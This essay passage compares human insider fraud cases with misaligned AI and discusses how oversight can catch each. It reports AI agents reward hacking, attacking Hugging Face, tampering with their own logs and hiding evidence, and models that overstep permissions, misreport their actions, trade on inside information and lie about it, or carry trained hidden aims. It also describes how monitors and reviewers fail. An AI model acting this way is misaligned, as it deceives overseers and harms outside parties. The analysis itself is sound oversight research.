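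Both studies cover only frauds that were detected, so they don't show how the undetected ones could be found. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated, based on the collapse of Arthur Andersen, that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. If the same were true of fraud by employees, tips would expose about 14% of all such frauds, rather than the 43% they expose among detected ones. Tips may also work less well against hidden frauds, because nobody has a reason to complain when the person acts alone, no colleague is curious and no customer loses money.

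### Warnings that nobody pursued

Nearly all of these organisations had received some warning earlier. *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995) describes documents that investigators prepared for Barings' administrators. In October 1994 the bank sent its treasurer, Tony Hawes, to Singapore to ask Leeson about his trading, but Leeson arranged at the last minute to be in London. In November Hawes suggested that another visit was probably needed, but it did not take place, and he was still pressing for one in January. The amount that Barings could not reconcile grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million by 24 February 1995.

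According to The Independent, the requests for money also came in oddly round amounts. A real margin call depends on that day's prices, so it is seldom a round number. Staff in London seem to have assumed that any difference between the cash and the clients' positions was for another Barings business.

In January 1995 an auditor found a discrepancy in the Singapore accounts. According to Kong, Leeson invented a transaction with an American firm to explain it and supplied a doctored payment statement. The same month, the Singapore exchange warned Barings about the volume of his trading, and senior managers replied that the bank had enough assets to back it. The Singapore government's investigators alleged that two executives, Peter Norris and James Bax, tried to cover up the discrepancy and later played it down, according to The Independent. The British inquiry did not share the investigators'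 belief in a conspiracy at the top of the bank.

Allfirst's parent company, AIB, had a similar chance in March 2000. Citibank asked whether Allfirst could cover a settlement of more than $1 billion. AIB said yes, but asked Allfirst's risk staff to make a "discreet" inquiry. They reported that Citibank owed Allfirst even more, so the payments would cancel out. This was true and answered Citibank's question, but nobody asked why one trader at a regional bank in Baltimore had such large positions.

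In November 2007 Eurex, the exchange where Kerviel traded German index futures, wrote twice to Société Générale about his activity. In one letter it noted that he had bought 6,000 contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The department that handled the letters sent Kerviel's explanations to his manager to verify, but the manager did not react. That month Fimat, the subsidiary that executed many of his trades, began an inquiry into the rapid growth of a desk he used. Its investigators suggested contacting Société Générale, but Fimat's managers thought this premature. The inquiry was still open when the fraud came to light.

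Regulators also missed a warning sign at Daiwa. Between 1992 and 1994, Federal Reserve examiners told the bank that Iguchi should not both trade securities and account for the trades. But they treated this as a weakness to correct in future and did not focus on the possibility that he was already using the arrangement to hide something. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, later admitted that "some clues were missed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1995). The examiners could also have asked Bankers Trust which securities it was holding for Daiwa.

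It is easy to judge the people who received these warnings too harshly, because a large trade or an odd letter usually has an innocent explanation, and nobody counted the warnings about honest traders that came to nothing. The later questions succeeded partly because somebody asked a different person. Société Générale's staff had asked Kerviel about his trades dozens of times before one manager telephoned the supposed counterparty. At Allfirst, the back office questioned a missing confirmation in about June 2000, and treasury managers accepted a late one from Rusnak himself. The fraud came out only when the back office asked the banks in Asia.

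People new to the accounts also helped uncover misconduct. Swanson did not normally handle Dixon's bank statements, and the clerk who questioned Leeson came from London. Neither had got used to the accounts or had an earlier decision to defend. Karolinska Institutet, which had already cleared Paolo Macchiarini, re-examined his case only after a television documentary prompted it to.

A warning that produces no result at first can still be useful later. The coworker's 1996 report about Montes contained too little to act on, and the investigator was probably right not to accuse her. But he interviewed her and kept a record, so when he received the FBI's description four years later, he already had a name to compare it with.

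## AI systems whose good results went with hidden misconduct

Ana Montes left few records because she memorised secrets instead of copying them. An AI system usually leaves many more, because its developer can save every command it runs and often its chain of thought, the text it writes as it works through a problem. Researchers have learned from such records that some AI systems cheated on tests, broke into computers and tried to falsify the records themselves.

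A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition. The goal can be as modest and short-term as getting a high score on a task. That leads to reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting how the task is scored instead of doing it.

Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a program that sorts lists, and will test it on ten lists. The system finds the ten lists and writes a program that prints the ten correct answers. The program passes every test but can't sort any other list, so trying an eleventh would expose the fabricated performance. Training can encourage such behaviour because it reinforces whatever earned a high score, including shortcuts the scorer missed.

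### A score that depends on how one counts cheating

In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the software ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

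The model cheated at a higher detected rate than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon therefore depended heavily on how the testers treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
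| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers discard the four cheating attempts. Its time horizon would then be below, above or exactly at that length, respectively.

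Counting every cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model the same credit for stealing an answer as for working it out. Discarding them overstates its ability if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, and in this case it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

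The cheating was fairly easy to see. METR also learned of incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR still found the overall picture reassuring, because a developer that notices and reports such misconduct would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It gave OpenAI some credit for not training the model against its chain of thought. A model penalised for writing about cheating might learn to keep it out of its chain of thought and continue to cheat.

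If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. A fall in observed misconduct could mean that models behave better or that they hide misconduct better. The evaluators say that telling these apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which they did not have here. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. The evaluators say this did not change their conclusions, but they warn readers not to treat their work as robust formal oversight.

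### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave a hacking test to tens of thousands of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Some attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and a large store of the agents' messages.

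Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that this was impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs, which they had not intended. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but some, mostly ones with impossible tasks, discovered while looking for ways to cheat that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

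Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They held back because they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for a way to make a false capture look genuine, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face in the hope of finding something useful. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to fool, so they could have just submitted the flags.

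The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive for attacking Hugging Face seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. They used AI to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. Nobody had time to check these labels carefully. The two motives are also hard to separate, since a record of someone else's attempt might show how the scorer had graded it.

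Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but ethical doubts seldom changed what they did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Among the exceptions, one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to e-mail the owner of a private dataset because it amounted to manipulating a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

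Reward hacking doesn't fully explain this behaviour. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments whose results could help only the others. An agent that pursued only its own score would not have run them. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. That may explain the behaviour, but pursuing the question was outside the investigators' remit.

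At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts also showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded, though as far as the investigators could tell, only in small tests. When the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. This makes a plot against OpenAI's staff less likely, but a false record misleads a human reader as easily as a scorer. Reviewers can therefore rely on a transcript to check an agent's process only if the agent can't edit it.

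The agents were trying to fabricate their performance, and they harmed an outside company in the process. Unlike Montes's spying, this harm was meant to improve their official results. By 13 July, when the period under investigation ended, they had not found a general way to trick the scorer. The incident is therefore better evidence of how far AI agents will go for a good score than of misconduct hidden by good results. It is also weak evidence about the products people use, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

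### A more persistent model that OpenAI shelved

Sometimes a developer finds the problem before release. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at persisting with hard tasks, but that internal tests also found more deceptive behaviour. The model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tried to use outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it tended to exceed its permissions without checking back.

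Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its limits. Suppose a user asks for a sales report, but the model isn't allowed to open one of the files it needs. If it stops to ask, it has no report to show, whereas getting into the file anyway lets it deliver a complete one. If the developer grades only the finished reports, training will favour the model that ignores the limit.

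This comes closest to good performance that hides risk, because the finished work may be real while the user doesn't know what the model did to produce it. The model's false accounts of its actions make the risk harder to notice. But these reports give no figures, so they don't show how often the model misbehaved or how good its work was.

One set of tests may not be enough to judge a model. OpenAI said that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But according to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in a simulation, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through a target's software suppliers. Both findings could be correct, because a model can respect limits better in most situations and worse in one that the developer's tests don't cover.

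Monitoring an AI system while it works can catch misconduct that reviewing the results later would miss. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to be offline during training, got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The alert did not depend on the quality of the model's answers.

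### Telling concealment from error

An AI system can give a false report without trying to deceive anyone, as happened during the Hugging Face investigation. The transcripts were far too long to read in the six days available, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. It wrote well over a thousand pages. While drafting a chart, one copy overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

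These look like plain errors, but another case is harder to classify. During the attack, an agent submitted a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private projects under a harmless-sounding description. The copy that summarised this episode did not make the deception clear. When the investigators had a further copy review the episode, it suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved it. The investigators found no specific evidence that either copy had deliberately played down the episode. They noticed no outright lies in the analysis but were not confident that they would have recognised one.

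Calling a false statement deceptive requires some evidence that the system had the correct information. In the attack, that evidence was the agents' written plans to fake a record. A model that wrongly says it ran a test may be lying, or it may have lost track of a long task. The user is misled either way, but the remedies differ. A second copy of the model may catch an error that the first one missed, but if the first was being deceptive, the second may have the same reason to deceive.

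### Models with a secret to find

No publicly known case, including these incidents, involves a deployed AI system that did excellent work for years in the service of a hidden long-term aim. This doesn't prove that none exists, because a well-hidden aim would be hard to find. Without a known case, researchers who want to practise looking for such an aim have to create one themselves.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early experiment on hidden misconduct in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 played a trader at an invented company that badly needed better results. Its manager had made clear that trading on inside information was unacceptable, but in many runs GPT-4 traded on a tip about an unannounced merger and gave the manager a different reason for the trade. When the manager asked directly, it often denied having known about the merger. This resembles hidden-risk performance because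 the simulated profit came with a legal risk that the company's trading results did not show.

Nobody had trained GPT-4 to do this, but the researchers had designed a situation that combined pressure with temptation. Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, report that later tests of this kind have produced blackmail, sabotage and attempts by models to copy themselves. They caution that a model that misbehaves in such a test won't necessarily do so in actual use. These tests are better at showing what misconduct a model is capable of than how often it would happen.

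In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret aim. During training, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score the first model's answers. The researchers wrote fictional documents claiming that reward models have odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. They trained their model on these documents and then rewarded it for exploiting some of the preferences. It then exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

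Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. Of the AI examples here, this model comes closest to genuinely performing well while serving a separate purpose, since most of its answers looked like an ordinary assistant's, though a strange recipe is far less serious than espionage.

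The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but a single team's failure is weak evidence, because that team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The teams also had good reason to expect to find something. A fuller test would include some models with no hidden aim, to see how often auditors report a hidden aim that isn't there. The training data also contained the documents that had taught the model what to exploit. If a model picked up a hidden aim by accident, there might be no such documents, and the auditors would have to find the aim in its behaviour or internal workings.

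## Which lessons carry over from people to AI systems

A lesson from the human cases may fail for AI systems, or work better for them than it did for people. Investigators caught Aldrich Ames partly through his bank deposits, and an AI system has no bank account. But the teams that found the hidden aim in Anthropic's test model could look inside it and read its training data, which nobody could do with Ana Montes.

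### Three comparisons with human insiders

Pistillo and colleagues draw the closest comparison, calling the insider risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind because AI models now have privileged access to important systems and can act on their own against their organisation's wishes. The American government has put such models on classified networks, but most of its insider-risk rules still cover only people. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to adapt their existing measures, for example by vetting AI models continuously and testing them for misconduct in the setting where they will work.

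Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, are more cautious. Martin used to run the British government's centre for protective security, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They expect some personnel security methods to help with AI, despite "profound differences in their underlying mechanisms".

In an essay, McCallum compares AI agents with rogue traders and imagines an agent that records sales orders that don't exist. People might not notice until a budget review or a prospective investor prompts someone to check whether the orders are real.

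A leaked file does the same damage whether a person or an AI system leaked it. In that sense Pistillo and colleagues are right, but the same measures won't necessarily prevent both leaks. Restricting access to the file works whatever the insider's reasons, while looking for gambling debts works only if debts tempt the insider. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a Google DeepMind safety argument that treated human stealth as equivalent to AI stealth, and classed this as an "unvalidated assumption".

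### A second copy as the checker

Banks separate the people who trade from the people who check trades. The AI counterpart is to have one model do the work and another review it, but the reviewer may be a copy of the first.

Suppose a model's reports contain 100 serious mistakes and a reviewer misses ten of them. A second, equally good reviewer whose misses are unrelated to the first one's would miss about one of those ten. Suppose instead that the second reviewer is a copy of the first. If five of the ten misses were bad luck and five came from a gap in the first reviewer's knowledge, the copy would probably catch most of the unlucky ones but none of the other five.

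Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different companies to check each other. This should help, though these models learn from much of the same public text and may share some mistakes.

AI reviewers can nevertheless be very good. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors they detect in papers that evaluate government policies. The first reasoning models found around 30%. About 18 months later, in July 2026, the best model found 99% when each paper contained a single error. This is strong evidence that AI systems can find mistakes in a text, but weaker evidence that they can detect fabrication, because a paper like Aidan Toner-Rodgers's could be free of mistakes and still describe an experiment that never took place.

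Anthropic used its own models to measure how much of its AI research Claude does, as its September 2026 post notes. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company examined internal records such as Slack messages and concluded that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. If the models tend to overrate what AI contributed, the 26% is too high, and asking another copy to repeat the ratings wouldn't reveal it. Staff could check by rating a random sample of the same tasks. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic recommends a similar check for safety tests, in which developers compare AI graders with human experts.

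A reviewer also needs to judge the evidence independently. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an incident report from Anthropic, which had used an AI monitor to search more than 140,000 transcripts for misconduct. Claude's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that Claude was working in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it saw that reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the commands and their results.

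Control staff at Société Générale made the mistake of accepting Jérôme Kerviel's explanations. Trusting an AI system's explanation can mislead a reviewer even if the system isn't lying, since Claude may have sincerely mistaken its surroundings for a simulation. But discarding the reasoning would also be a mistake, because in the Hugging Face attack it was the main evidence of what the agents intended. A reviewer could judge the actions first and read the explanation afterwards.

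### Records the system cannot edit

Most of the rogue traders, embezzlers and spies were exposed by records or other information they could not edit. This lesson carries over well to AI systems. A company can compare an AI agent's sales orders with the payments its bank received, just as Allfirst eventually compared John Rusnak's options with the records of banks in Asia.

Anthropic had a model read transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool, and sort the sessions by purpose. Anthropic then checked the labels against independent records that the software keeps automatically. In more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code, those records showed code changes. This supports the labels, but it doesn't show whether the code was any good.

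Some work has no outside record. If an agent summarises 500 documents and leaves out an important one, no bank or customer has a record that would reveal the omission, so someone has to check the summary against the documents. An agent may also be able to alter the log of its own actions, as some of the agents in the July attack did in small tests, so the log has to be stored where the agent cannot write to it.

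Even a complete and accurate log is useless if nobody reads it. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators of that attack spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of what the agents had left behind. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A monitor screened each action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. Mint adds that a second system examines the work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

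People read only 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000, and AI systems choose which ones. The systems may choose very well, but the readers can't judge that from the 50 they see. To check the selection, they could also read 50 transcripts picked at random from those the systems did not pass on.

Outsiders who want to check an AI company have a similar problem, because the company holds the records. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had to rely on Anthropic's internal report alone for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models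 might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

Giving one reviewer better access doesn't let everyone else check that reviewer's work. Anthropic redacted much of a related METR report on the speed of Anthropic's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have helped others go faster. The reviewer's own interests also matter. Anthropic has since named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator with access like an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group.

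### Replacing the worker

Mandatory leave exposes some frauds because a replacement sees what the absent employee was hiding. McCallum proposes adapting it to AI by periodically clearing an agent's memory or swapping in a new agent to continue the work.

Whether starting afresh helps depends on where the fault is. Martin and Mercer describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep modifying a system's instructions until it behaves badly. Starting again with clean instructions would fix that. But if training produced the fault, a fresh copy of the same model has it too, as if Dixon had replaced Rita Crundwell with someone who had the same habits and debts.

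A different model is a better replacement if it checks the original records. If it starts from the old agent's notes, it may continue whatever the old agent was doing, like the colleague who collected Crundwell's mail and set her letters aside. The company should keep a copy of the memory it clears, since that may be the best evidence of what went wrong. It should also cancel the old agent's permissions. Martin and Mercer note that people who change jobs often keep their former access rights, and that an AI system might gain more rights by claiming to need them for its work.

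A company can also give an AI system's task to a second model at the same time, without stopping or notifying the first, which no employer can do with people. If both models produce similar purchase orders, that offers some reassurance. If the orders differ, someone can look into why, though honest workers often differ too.

### Colleagues that do not report

Many frauds come to light because an employee reports a colleague. Similar reporting could work among AI agents, which often see one another's messages. But in the July attack, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, and investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

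Among people, having more witnesses usually makes a report more likely. If ten colleagues notice something odd and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. This lesson carries over poorly to copies of one AI model, because they don't decide independently. If 1,200 agents did, each would need only a 0.1% chance of reporting for at least one report to be 70% likely. But if a model's training has made it carry on without reporting in a certain situation, most of its copies will probably do the same, and adding more of them changes little.

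One incident can't show that AI agents never report. The agents may have had no obvious way to reach a person. A developer could give them one and train them to use it. Using a different model as the witness should help for the same reason it helps with reviewing.

Developers would have to be careful when training AI systems to report problems. Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing among the insider risks from AI, because some models in tests have sent information to outsiders without telling the people in charge. A system that is ready to report could therefore expose a fraud or leak a secret, depending on where it sends the report. The number of reports is another difficulty. If each of 30,000 agents raised one false alarm a month, staff would receive about 1,000 a day.

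### Results that look too good

Barings should have asked how Nick Leeson earned so much from supposedly risk-free trades. An AI developer can similarly ask why a model does far better on one test than on similar ones.

Surprisingly good performance is a weaker sign of cheating in AI than in banking, because AI systems do improve very quickly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. The rise in error detection from 30% to 99% would also have looked suspicious to anyone who expected steady progress. A developer who treated every jump as probable cheating would usually be investigating real improvements.

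A useful way to check an AI agent's reported result is to work out what it would have required, as Société Générale's inspectors did with Kerviel's official profits. Suppose an agent reports that it ran 2,000 software tests that take three seconds each. Running them one after another would take 100 minutes. If the log shows that the agent finished in four minutes, it either ran at least 25 at a time or didn't run them all. The computer's own records will usually show which happened.

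Good safety scores need the same scrutiny. Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would score very well on a test that counts refusals but fail people who need help.

### What is easier and harder to examine

A developer can put an AI system in the same situation repeatedly. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer can also change one detail, such as whether the instructions mention a monitor, and see whether the behaviour changes. The CIA could not rerun the same week of Ames's life to see whether an upcoming polygraph changed his behaviour.

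These runs are less informative if the model detects that it is being tested, a possibility Barrett and colleagues raise. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test may pass all 300 runs, for the same reason that a competent spy passes ten annual reviews. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because tests often look artificial and the model may have learned to respond differently to artificial situations. Copying real tasks closely makes tests harder to detect, but a test of dangerous behaviour can seldom be entirely real.

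False alarms also do less harm with AI. An agency that wrongly suspects an officer can ruin a career. Pausing an AI system for a day may delay some work, so a developer can reasonably investigate much weaker signs.

Background checks carry over poorly. Martin and Mercer find that none of the usual checks, such as those for criminal records, debts and suspicious associates, has a direct equivalent for AI systems. They suggest that training data is the closest equivalent to a person's associates, and that a public register of wrongdoing by AI systems could serve as a criminal record. Both could be useful, but neither would be as revealing as Ames's deposits.

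Punishment also carries over poorly, because it is unclear what would count as punishing an AI system. A company can retire a model, but there is little reason to assume that the prospect deters it. Martin and Mercer apply deterrence to outsiders who might try to manipulate an AI system, which makes more sense.

Copies of an AI model share the same faults, which makes their risk different from that of a human workforce. Suppose an employer has 1,000 workers, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious fault. It should expect about ten faulty workers and will almost certainly have at least one. If it uses 1,000 copies of one AI model with a 1% chance of the same fault, there is a 99% chance that none has it and a 1% chance that they all do. The expected number of faulty workers or copies is the same, but with the AI model the employer faces a small chance of widespread failure instead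 of a steady number of small problems. Copying also makes faults easier to find, because anyone who finds the fault in one copy has found it in all of them.

A good record can also become outdated for different reasons in people and AI systems. Most known human insiders turned against their employer after joining, according to Martin and Mercer. An AI model's behavior can change because its developer updates it or its user changes its instructions, rather than because of a personal event such as a divorce. The record of the old version is then only partial evidence about the new one.

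### The objection that AI systems lack human motives

One could object that the human cases are no guide to AI systems if those systems lack the motives that lead people to steal or spy, such as wanting money or hating a government's policies. Barrett and colleagues summarise British guidance on insider risk as saying that malign behaviour requires motivation as well as capability and opportunity. Martin and Mercer argue that misleading answers from language models don't show deceitful intent, because the models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense.

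The objection doesn't apply to hidden-risk performance, which doesn't require intent even in people. Suppose a developer trains an AI system to buy machine parts and rewards it for low prices. The system may come to favour suppliers that are cheap because they keep no spare stock. Its results will look excellent until a supplier's factory burns down and the parts stop arriving. Neither the developer nor the system was trying to take that risk.

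A system that fabricates its performance by printing the expected answers instead of solving the problem needs only to pursue a high score on one task. American rules on insider risk also cover unwitting harm, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, so an agency can apply them to AI without settling what goals a model has.

Montes spied for Cuba for 16 years, through changes of job and subject. Spy cases like hers are a good model for an AI system only if the system has a similarly stable hidden aim, meaning that it keeps steering towards the same unofficial result across many different tasks. This is hard to do, especially for a system that starts each task with no memory of the last. The system probably doesn't have to be conscious, though. Hardly anyone thinks a chess program is conscious, yet it keeps working towards checkmate and changes its plan when the opponent blocks it.

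People disagree about whether present AI systems have hidden aims that last beyond a single task. After Claude broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this explanation, according to a critic's list quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A misconfigured test can explain how Claude reached real systems, but not fully why it attacked them. Even if Claude had a misaligned goal, that goal might have lasted only as long as the task. Anthropic's auditing experiment showed that training can give a model a hidden aim, but the researchers did this deliberately.

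If an AI system has no hidden aim, most of the lessons still apply. Reviewers can still catch mistakes and cheating by checking outside records and working out what a result would have required. A second copy of the system is a better reviewer in this case because it has no reason to cover for the first, though it may share the same blind spots. If other AI systems fail to report problems, the cause lies in their training and instructions, which a developer can work on. A good record is also better evidence because the system isn't behaving well to gain access, though the record still can't reveal a rare loss that hasn't happened yet.

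If models had no hidden aims, the lessons from counter-intelligence would be much less useful. Developers would have little need to ask whether a model was passing tests strategically or to search inside it for a hidden aim. But good work doesn't show that a model has no such aim, as Ana Montes also did good work while spying for Cuba. Some developers will therefore have to search anyway.
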